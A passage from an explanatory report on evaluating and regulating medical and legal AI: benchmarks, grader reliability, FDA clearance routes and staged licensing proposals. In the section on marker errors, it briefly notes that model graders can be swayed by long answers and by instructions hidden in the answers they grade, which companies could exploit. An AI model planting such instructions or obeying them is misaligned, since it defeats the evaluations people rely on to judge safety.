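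NOHARM's results are easier to interpret because Wu and colleagues counted the cases in which following the advice could have led to severe harm. They tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search guidelines and journals before answering. The share of such cases ranged from 2.9 per cent for the best system to 24.6 per cent for the worst, and the clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Giving no advice would have carried that risk in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than even the worst system's.

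More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The Cura developers found a similar pattern on HealthBench, where their starting model lost most of its points through omissions rather than bad advice. Omissions are dangerous because a doctor reading a plan can spot a strange drug but may not notice a missing test.

The NOHARM figure probably overstates how often a competent reader would be misled. Its marker was strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. The count applies to someone who treats the plan as complete and follows it blindly.

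### Legal evaluations

Early tests of legal AI focused on whether it invented law. Drozdov and colleagues cite a 2025 Stanford study in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers for 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Those products are now old, so the figures should not be used to describe current ones.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, then compared legal AI products with lawyers. In its first report, in February 2025, lawyers did better at editing contracts and searching company filings, while AI tools did better at some simpler tasks, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Its October 2025 report covered legal research. Law firms contributed 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, the quality of cited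 sources for 40 per cent, and presentation for 10 per cent. The four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the lawyers, who could use anything except generative AI, scored 69 per cent, according to Vals AI's *VLAIR*.

The lawyers may have been better than that score suggests, because their shorter answers were often correct but lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer. The selection of products was also a problem. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Ambrogi (2025), in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, pointed out that the three biggest AI legal research platforms did not take part. A certifier could not let a company withhold its result after seeing it.

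The 2026 evaluations are much harder. In *Legal Research Bench*, systems search the web and case law for up to three hours per question. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its citations are valid. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4 per cent of the available points, but only 42.9 per cent of its answers passed. Across all 13 models tested, about 41 per cent of failed answers missed at least one of the most important criteria, so pedantic marking explains only part of the gap. By November 2026 the best system, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 55.8 per cent, according to Vals AI's leaderboard.

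Harvey's test is probably the best current evaluation of legal work as a whole, because it requires finished memos and contracts, not just answers to questions. It has 1,250 public tasks in 24 practice areas, with about 60 criteria per task, and another 120 unpublished tasks. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* from November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon fully passed 27.1 per cent of the unpublished tasks, the highest rate of any model, although it met 96.3 per cent of the criteria. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6 per cent of the criteria and passed 16.3 per cent of the tasks.

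These numbers conflict less than they seem to. If a system has a 96.3 per cent chance of meeting each criterion and its misses fall at random, it will meet all 60 criteria on a task only about 10 per cent of the time. Argon did better because its misses were concentrated in some tasks.

Neither set of pass rates shows that a system falls below the standard of care. The criteria in Harvey's test include formatting choices, and a competent associate could easily miss one of 57 items. Neither evaluation reports how often lawyers would pass under the same rule. Without that figure, a certifier cannot tell whether a pass rate of 27 per cent is alarmingly low or higher than most law firms would achieve.

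### Experts who disagree and rubrics with mistakes

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had marked the same answer against the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5 per cent of these cases. The marker's identity explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in marks, so differences in strictness were not the main cause. Physicians agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so clearer test cases would reduce it a little.

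Legal writing is also hard for one person to grade reliably. *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade written legal answers (Nagl, 2026), cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17.

A certifier could use more markers, but a rubric based on their majority view might fail advice that the law accepts because a respectable minority of the profession would give it. Nagl found no study that tested whether an automatic grader of legal answers accepts defensible alternatives to the model answer. Someone could test this fairly easily by giving the grader answers that reach different but respectable conclusions.

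Rubrics also contain mistakes. Harvey removed 17 criteria from its unpublished tasks because no system could have met them. Under all-pass grading, one such criterion makes every system fail the task. *Position* (2026) found that medical guidelines supported 881 of HealthBench Professional's 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. Guidelines are not the standard of care, so some of the 28 may still be right, but a certifier would have to find out which.

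Even the way experts phrase a criterion can change the score. Some criteria in HealthBench Professional give full marks for doing "at least one of the following". In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split each of these into separate items, shared the points among them and marked the same answers again. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points on the affected conversations and by 3 to 6 on the whole test. Splitting all the bundled criteria did not change the ranking of six models marked by the same grader. The problem therefore matters to a certifier with a pass mark of 60, though a hospital choosing between products can ignore it.

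### Errors that the marker misses

An AI model grading answers can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In a check of *Legal Research Bench*, the grader's pass-or-fail verdict matched that of a majority of three attorneys on 39 of 45 answers. On 52 HealthBench conversations re-examined in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), however, model graders scored about 0.67 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.73 for agreement among physicians. Nagl also reports that model graders favour long answers and sometimes follow instructions hidden in the answers they are grading. A company with a lot of money at stake could exploit both weaknesses.

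A larger problem is that a marker can follow the rubric perfectly and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to questions from three medical evaluations, planted one clinical error in each answer and left the rest unchanged. They marked the original and altered answers with the same rubric. On all three evaluations, the two versions most often got the same score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no difference to the score.

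Each result is the chance that the original answer scores higher than the altered one, counting ties as half. A perfect rubric would score 100 per cent, and random guessing would score 50. HealthBench scored 59.9 per cent, and HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per conversation, scored close to 50. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the HealthBench errors, and in 80 per cent of their reviews they concluded that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often.

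Because these errors were planted, the study does not show how often systems make them, but it does show that a good score is weak evidence of their absence. In the lisinopril example, an answer that stopped the drug and recommended a safer one at a hundred times the right dose could score 40 out of 40. NOHARM's long list of bad actions reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a plan that names the right drug with a different dose can receive half credit.

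Checking every claim against outside sources would help. When Farrow and colleagues tried this on pairs of answers that had tied, their checker picked out 89 per cent of the planted errors as claims to check and flagged 88 per cent of those as unsupported. But it also flagged claims in 55 per cent of the original answers. A certifier could use such a tool to choose answers for doctors to read, but not to fail a system automatically.

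### Which cases, and how much conversation

A score describes the cases in the test, which may differ from the cases in a clinic. About a third of HealthBench Professional came from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. This helps find faults, but the resulting score can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use. NOHARM's physicians picked cases with enough detail to answer, and *Legal Research Bench* includes only questions with objective answers. Both choices make marking easier but leave out some of the hardest professional work, which is deciding what to do when information is missing or opinions differ.

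Most of these evaluations also grade only a single reply. In the Vals research study, neither the lawyers nor the products could ask a follow-up question. Wu and colleagues added clarifying information to their cases because the systems could not look it up in the patient's chart. A doctor who lacked a kidney test result would ask for it and then change the plan. A system that answers sensibly when given the result may still fail to ask for it when it is missing.

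Some newer tests require a system to do more of the work. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which has 100 tasks in which a system must find information in a simulated health record, take actions and document them. Software checks the final state of the record, so the marker does not have to rely on the system's account of its work. A certifier could extend the test by adding a simulated patient who reveals important facts only when asked.

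### The worst of several attempts

A patient receives a single answer from a system, not the average of its answers, and a differently worded question might have produced a better or worse one. Wu and colleagues tested this with their 1,000 variants. Every model did worse when irrelevant details of the case changed, although the clinical search tools declined less than the general models.

The gap between a system's typical and worst attempts depends on whether its errors are random or tied to particular cases. Suppose a system makes a severe error in 5 per cent of its answers and answers ten versions of each patient's question. If the errors are random, 40 per cent of patients will get at least one answer with a severe error. If the system always fails on the same patients, only 5 per cent will. In NOHARM, the correlation between results on the same case was between 0.5 and 0.85, where 1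 would mean that all versions of a case gave the same result. Under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), correlations in that range would mean that between about 7 and 14 per cent of patients get at least one such answer.

So a count based on single answers can miss a sizeable share of the patients at risk, but most of the danger comes from cases the system repeatedly gets wrong. The Cura developers saw something similar on HealthBench, where the best of several attempts scored little better than the average. Asking such a system again would do little to fix an omission it makes nearly every time. Drozdov and colleagues ran each model only once per question, so their results don't measure how much legal answers vary between attempts. All-pass grading doesn't measure this either, because it only requires an answer to meet every criterion once.

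Averages can also hide cases that get worse from one version to the next. During one round of training, Cura's average on HealthBench Professional rose from 50.3 to 60.1, but its score fell by 25 points on a subset of cases that had got worse. Some answers will score lower by chance whenever a test is repeated, but the developers took the drop seriously enough to discard a version that a certifier looking only at the average would have approved.

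### What a certifier could write

A certifier could use a high score on HealthBench Professional to report that a system's answers earned a certain share of the points physicians had assigned. That share is useful for comparing products, but it gives almost no information about dangerous errors. NOHARM supports the stronger statement that 2.9 per cent of the best system's plans for the consultations tested had potential for severe harm if someone followed them as complete advice. This figure doesn't show whether the system met the standard of care, because the doctors rated how bad the harm could be, not whether a competent colleague could have made the same error.

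A certifier could close much of that gap by building its own test. For the blood-pressure system, it could draw renewal requests at random from last year's requests at clinics in the state, keep them secret from the developer and run each one several times. Doctors would read every answer that the marker failed, along with a random sample of those it passed, and decide whether any competent doctor could have written them. It could then write something like this:

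> Version 2.3 answered each of 2,000 renewal requests five times. The requests were drawn at random from those that clinics in this state received last year. Doctors reviewed every answer that the automatic marker failed and 500 that it passed. For three requests, at least one of the five answers was a renewal that two of three doctors said no competent doctor would have issued. The doctors found no such renewal among the 500 passed answers they reviewed.

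That would be far better evidence than an exam score. But there could still be dangerous renewals among the thousands of passed answers that no doctor had read, and 2,000 requests may be too few to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

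## The view that clinical AI should be cleared as a medical device

Unlike a private certifier, a regulator could stop a company from selling a system that failed that test. Since 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has controlled which new medical devices may go on sale, and some people want it to do the same for clinical AI. They think a company whose product diagnoses or treats people should show that the product is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it, and should monitor it afterwards.

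Patients can't judge a diagnostic program for themselves, and many clinics lack the staff to test one. An FDA reviewer can read a company's confidential data, ask for another study and refuse permission, while the researchers behind a public benchmark can only publish a ranking. A faulty program can also do more damage than a careless doctor, because every clinic that installs it gets the same fault. Unlike an exam score, a device application has to describe a particular product and its intended use. The FDA then only has to decide whether the software does more good than harm for that use, not whether it resembles a doctor.

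### When software counts as a device

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The same language model can therefore be part of a device in one product and not in another. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, gives the example of Dexcom, which added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give users personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission. The FDA also does not currently oversee general-purpose chatbots, although people often ask them medical questions.

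In 2016 Congress also excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or sensor.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's notes or published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

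A program that reads a patient's notes and shows the doctor three suitable drugs, with the guideline behind each, can meet all four conditions. A program that reads a photograph of the retina fails the first, and one that tells a patient which drug to take fails the third.

The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 to let software offer a single recommendation without being regulated as a device when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Under the guidance, it still matters whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The blood-pressure system could not use the exemption because no doctor looks at each renewal.

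### Three routes to the market

The FDA puts medical devices in three classes by risk. Class I devices are low risk, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices are moderate risk and include most AI devices. Class III devices are high risk. The class largely determines which of three review routes a company takes, and each route requires the company to prove something different.

| Route | Typical use | What the company must show |
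|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Class II device with a similar device already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one (the predicate) |
| De Novo | New kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate | Its benefits outweigh its risks, given rules that the FDA sets for this kind of device |
| Premarket approval | Class III device | Valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

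Substantial equivalence means that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and is at least as safe and effective. Its technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions. A company can often show this with laboratory tests, without treating any patients. This is sensible when the predicate has a good record, but the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so a 510(k) is only as informative as the evidence for the first device in the chain.

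### An eye test that works without a doctor

IDx-DR shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018, making it the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Many people with diabetes don't get the regular eye examinations that would catch it.

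A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both of the patient's eyes with a particular model of camera. The software then checks the photographs for disease, so no doctor has to interpret them. If it detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, it recommends another screening in 12 months. It gives no result if the images are too poor.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. The company locked the software beforehand so that nobody could adjust it in response to the results. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography used the system after a short training session. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients' eyes,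 and specialists at an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's output.

The investigators had set two thresholds in advance. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detected, had to exceed 85 per cent, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly reported as negative, had to exceed 82.5 per cent. They had complete reference results for 852 patients, and the software could give an answer for 819 of them.

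| | Software referred the patient | Software gave a negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading centre found more than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Reading centre did not | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity was 87.4 per cent and specificity 89.5 per cent. The published paper reports 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, because the investigators had recruited extra patients with poor blood-sugar control and adjusted the figures for this. Both pairs of figures exceed the thresholds, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a true sensitivity slightly below the 85 per cent threshold.

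Few AI products have had a test this good. It used real patients, the staff who would operate the system in practice, a fixed version of the software and an independent answer key. The results support the conclusion that, with that camera and in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, the software detects more than mild disease in roughly 87 per cent of those who have it and correctly gives a negative result for about 90 per cent of those who do not.

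The trial doesn't show that the patients kept more of their sight, since it measured detection and not what happened afterwards. It also doesn't show how well eye doctors would have done, because none examined the same patients for comparison. The software checks for only one disease, so a diabetic patient with glaucoma as advanced as Barbara Helling's could get a correct negative result. The FDA warned about this when it authorised the device, saying that patients would still need a complete eye examination at ages 40 and 60, and whenever they had symptoms.

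The De Novo decision also created a new category of device, so later companies could use IDx-DR as a predicate. EyeArt, another retinal screening system, won 510(k) clearance in 2020. The rules for the category require data on clinical performance, so later companies had to run their own studies. A 510(k) can therefore rest on strong evidence if the FDA's rules require it.

### The evidence behind other AI devices

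Most AI devices have much less clinical evidence to support them. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public summaries for 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them, or 56 per cent. According to the summaries, the companies had done no such study for another 218. Of the 505 studies, only 41 were described as prospective, meaning researchers planned the study before collecting the data, and 12 were randomised. Fewer than a third of the 505 reported results separately for men and women.

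A second review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), covered 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2023. Fewer than 1 per cent of the devices' summaries reported any patient outcomes, such as survival or complications.

These reviews probably make the evidence look somewhat worse than it is, because public summaries leave out much of what companies submit and some devices don't need a clinical study. Software that sharpens a scan or measures the volume of a heart chamber, for example, can be checked against known images, and a trial with patients might add little. But hospitals have to choose products from the public record, which for many products doesn't show whether the software works on patients like theirs.

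Recalls give some idea of the faults that clearance misses. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical trial, but most AI devices lack one, so this doesn't prove that a trial would have caught the faults. A recall can also be a routine software fix, and a device may have no recalls because its users don't notice or report its errors. Still, faults that appear within months of release suggest that some devices were not tested enough before sale.

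### Approving future changes in advance

A company that significantly changes a device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every month. The FDA therefore lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result each must achieve, and how each could affect risk. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them.

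UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, has one of these plans. A clinician sets the starting dose, maximum dose, target blood sugar and rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the app works out the next dose from the clinician's rule. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* sets out the plan, which allows UpDoc to add newly approved insulins, translate the app into Spanish or Mandarin, take readings from new sensors, raise the highest dose a clinician can set, and support mealtime doses based on carbohydrates. Every change must pass all of its automated tests, and readings imported from a new source must exactly match those a patient types in. The dose calculation must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

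Mealtime dosing is a substantial addition for a company to make without another review. The plan is workable because a programmer can write down the correct dose for any set of inputs and check that the new version produces it, which nobody can do for open-ended advice. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that changes to generative systems, including updates to the underlying model and its instructions, may be hard to specify in advance. The changes listed in UpDoc's plan do not include replacing the language model that talks to patients.

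### Whether the FDA has authorised a language model

UpDoc's maker describes the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with a patient-facing large language model, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. But in September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative AI devices.

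The two statements are easier to reconcile in light of what the FDA reviewed. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. In the FDA's summary, the first part appears as a "Conversation Service", with no mention of a language model. The summary compares UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system, and lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The evidence consisted of software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The FDA (2025) wrote in its clearance letter that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to its predicate for the stated uses, and a certifier can't infer more than that from the letter.

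The FDA has cleared a product that contains a language model, but there is no public sign that the agency has accepted a language model's clinical judgment. Confining the model to conversation is a sensible design, but the model's mistakes can still affect the dose. If a patient says "seventy" and the model records 170, the algorithm will calculate the wrong dose even if it works correctly.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

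On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions about how the agency should treat these devices. The FDA emphasizes on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It is still the fullest account so far of how the agency might evaluate a system like the blood-pressure one.

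The paper starts by placing risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing the user to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how serious the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reproduces the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

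| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises the user | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would judge advice by its substance, so a specific instruction still directs the patient even if it ends with "talk to your doctor". A conversation that starts with general facts can also lead to an instruction several messages later. The agency may treat advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to doctors, because patients are less able to spot an error. It also counts unnecessary alarm as a harm, so a system that sent every caller to hospital would not be safe.

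For evidence before sale, the FDA proposes a competency assessment "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The FDA reasons that nobody tests a doctor on every case she might meet, and that software with open-ended inputs can't be tested that way either. The assessment would examine the finished product with its instructions, data sources and safeguards, so a good score for the underlying model would not be enough.

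The first stage, benchmarking, tests the system outside the clinic on up to ten abilities. Several of these match gaps in the evaluations that doctors and lawyers have built. The system would have to ask useful follow-up questions, calculate doses from weight and kidney function, admit uncertainty, stay within its intended use and give consistent answers when someone repeats or rewords a question. Systems that take several steps by themselves would also have to recognise when a tool has failed, and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. The company would set its scoring rubrics and pass marks in advance. The experts and any language models marking the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer.

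The second stage confirms the results under clinical conditions. The FDA lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour and contact with patients:

1. Running the system on records from past patients.
2. Running it silently alongside real care, which the paper calls shadow deployment.
3. Having trained actors play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. Carrying out a prospective study, sometimes with randomisation.

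Riskier devices would need more. For the blood-pressure system, a company could use the second method by sending the system every renewal request at a dozen clinics for three months and hiding its decisions from the doctors. Reviewers could then examine each case where the system and the doctor disagreed. This would be a better test than a set of old requests, because it would include incomplete records and requests that nobody had thought to put in a test.

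The paper leaves open the hardest numbers, which are the size of these studies and the pass marks. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper never discusses how to write the design requirements for a generative AI device, which would form the basis of its pass marks. She thinks this question should arguably have come before any discussion of risk and testing. Covington adds that the paper doesn't relate the two axes to Classes I, II and III.

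After sale, the company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the model changes. Independent clinicians might review samples of real answers, and statistical checks might be used to detect declining performance. The FDA also suggests that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily give it confidential files on their training data, known failures and planned updates. Device companies could then refer to a file in their applications without seeing it, though they would still have to prove that their own products work.

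### What the responses disputed

More than 500 comments arrived, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One of the main disputes is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, a trade that the paper raises.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version in one population, can bankrupt a small company, and can't reveal problems that only appear in use. Lenz doubts the FDA will make the trade. She notes that earlier guidance offered a similar one for other devices and that, in her experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept it.

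Monitoring is necessary, but it is a weak substitute for testing when errors are rare and serious. Suppose the blood-pressure system goes on sale issuing one dangerous renewal in every 500 requests, twice its limit, and handles 200,000 requests a year. In its first six months it would issue about 200 dangerous renewals. Doctors who reviewed 200 random answers a month would expect to find two or three of them in that time, compared with about one if the system were exactly at its limit, so they could not reliably tell a bad system from an acceptable one. Substituting monitoring for testing makes more sense for low-risk advice, or for a system whose decisions a clinician still approves during the monitoring period.

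People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. Provider groups told the FDA that the companies that make generative AI devices should be responsible for their safety and performance because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, medical groups also wanted manufacturers to do the reporting and patients wanted more of it, while device companies opposed new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. The providers have a good point about access, since a clinic can't inspect a model that a company updates remotely, but the company still needs the clinic to tell it what happened to the patient.

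A third dispute is over which products the rules should cover. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to leave out tools that don't meet the legal definition of a device. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not their makers market them for health. His position addresses a gap, because a company can avoid the definition by calling its product a general assistant, even if millions of people use it for medical advice.

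Others doubt that new rules are needed. RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* quotes AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, as arguing in the previous round of consultation that the existing framework was probably robust enough for generative AI. Lenz makes a milder version of this point when she says that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do.

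The FDA may also lack the authority for some of its ideas, and it says the paper does not address this. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing law, while those for monitoring afterwards may require new powers. Some legal experts have a more basic concern about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states decide who may practise medicine, and some legislators want them to license AI as well. If the FDA tested software for clinical competence, it would be doing something close to a medical board's job under a law written for products. A court might accept that more readily for an insulin calculator than for a system that takes a patient's history, diagnoses and prescribes.

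### Safe and effective, but compared with what?

Under FDA regulations, a device is safe when its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, and effective when it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients. Both definitions apply to a whole population of patients, while the standard of care is based on what a competent professional would have done for a particular patient.

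IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. Many people with diabetes would otherwise have had no eye examination that year, and for them an 87 per cent chance of detection is a large improvement. The FDA could therefore reasonably conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks. But nobody asked whether a competent specialist would have missed the same 25 patients and, as with the cervical screeners, the detection rate alone doesn't show this.

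A 510(k) clearance provides even less evidence about professional standards, because it compares the device with another product. UpDoc's clearance shows that the app is substantially equivalent to d-Nav, but it can't show that an endocrinologist would have chosen the same doses, because the app applies whatever rule the clinician has entered.

Authorisation also doesn't cover how doctors use a device or respond to its results. A doctor can breach the standard of care with an authorised product by using it on the wrong patient or by ignoring symptoms after a negative result. Authorisation usually has no expiry date, whereas the care the law expects changes with medical knowledge. Whether FDA authorisation protects the manufacturer from a lawsuit is a separate question that depends partly on the regulatory route the device took.

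The FDA would narrow the gap if it acted on one of the August paper's suggestions. For open-ended answers, the paper proposes comparing a device with "a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care", or with a median clinician in practice. WSGR, a law firm, notes that the FDA is also asking whether some devices should be judged against the care patients would get without them, which could mean a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A system that gave sound advice to 90 per cent of patients in a town without a doctor could easily pass that test and fail a comparison with clinicians. Its authorisation might read the same whichever comparison the company had used, so a certifier would have to find out which it was before saying anything about the standard of care.

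## The view that AI should be licensed in stages, like a practitioner

IDx-DR was fairly easy for the FDA to judge because it looks for one disease in photographs from one model of camera. A clinic might use a single language model to interpret lab results, suggest antibiotic doses and answer patients' messages, and soon find other uses for it. Supporters of staged licensing think no single approval can cover a system like that. They would treat it the way states treat a new doctor, who passes examinations, works under supervision, gains independence for particular kinds of work and can lose that independence.

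Bakul Patel, who used to run the FDA's digital health work, and David Blumenthal, a former federal health official, made an early version of this argument in *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eric Bressman and three colleagues developed it in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bressman's team argues that the FDA's rules work best for a narrow tool from a single manufacturer. With generative AI, one company may build the model, another may adapt it and others may add plug-ins, so it is unclear which is accountable. The team compares current worries about AI with those of the late nineteenth century, when patients faced quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors, and states responded by licensing doctors.

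Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorse licensing in stages in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), especially for systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Bergman told Penn LDI that software that only helps doctors work faster can't close a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of doctors still limits the amount of care. Only software that handles some care with little or no supervision adds capacity.

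If he is right, regulators need a way to decide when to grant a system that independence. Supervised practice is an attractive option because it involves real patients rather than simulated ones, and a doctor is there to catch mistakes. Each time the doctor overrules the system, the regulator learns something about what the system would have done alone.

### From examination to independence

The two teams propose similar stages.

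| Stage | Bressman's team | Bergman's team |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Technical tests of each ability the system will use | Scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the USMLE, plus any relevant specialty exams |
| Supervised practice | A pilot at a nationally accredited health system, which they compare to a residency | A set number of patients at the clinic, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
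| Limited licence | Named functions, patient groups and degree of independence, which each hospital can narrow further | A defined scope in one setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone |
| Renewal | Updated tests every year, with reports on clinical performance | Renewal every one or two years, with continuing monitoring |

Bressman's team would also let a licensing board put a system on probation, require fixes, or suspend or revoke its licence. The board would list disciplined models in a public database, much as American medical boards report doctors to a national data bank.

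Liability would depend on how independently the system acts. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while the system's licence is restricted, or when it performs a high-risk function. Developers would become liable as their systems gained independence, which would mostly happen with lower-risk functions. Bergman says that under his team's proposal the institution deploying a system would also carry real responsibility.

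It makes sense for whoever makes the final decision to answer for it, but this gives a developer a reason to keep its product under supervision indefinitely, since it can collect the fees while doctors and hospitals pay for the errors. It is also unclear who should pay when doctors check only a small share of a system's decisions. If a doctor checks one in every 20 of the blood-pressure system's renewals and an unchecked one harms a patient, the doctor will not have seen that renewal, but the developer can still say that its system was under supervision.

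Most current systems would pass the examination, so nearly all the useful evidence would have to come from supervised practice, which is hardest to arrange where the software is most needed. Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. Somebody else would have to supervise the system there, perhaps remotely, or the centre would have to rely on results from a hospital with different patients. Bergman warns against relying on results from elsewhere. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, as proof that good reports from a vendor don't guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients.

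An AI system also differs from a doctor after the licence is granted, because the company could replace its model over a weekend. Annual retesting would come too late for patients whom the new version treats in the meantime, so the licence would have to specify which changes require another period of supervision. Suspending the licence would also be more disruptive than suspending one doctor's, since it could leave thousands of people without care if 500 clinics depend on the system. A regulator might therefore hesitate even with good evidence of harm.

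Both teams want the federal government to set the standard. Bressman's team proposes a federal digital licensing board, while the FDA would still assess products before sale and state medical boards would handle discipline. Bergman's team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. The FDA's August proposal to assess software's competence would give the agency part of that job. Meanwhile, the states are writing their own rules. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that legislators introduced more than 280 health-related AI bills in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

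### The Cicero Institute's model act

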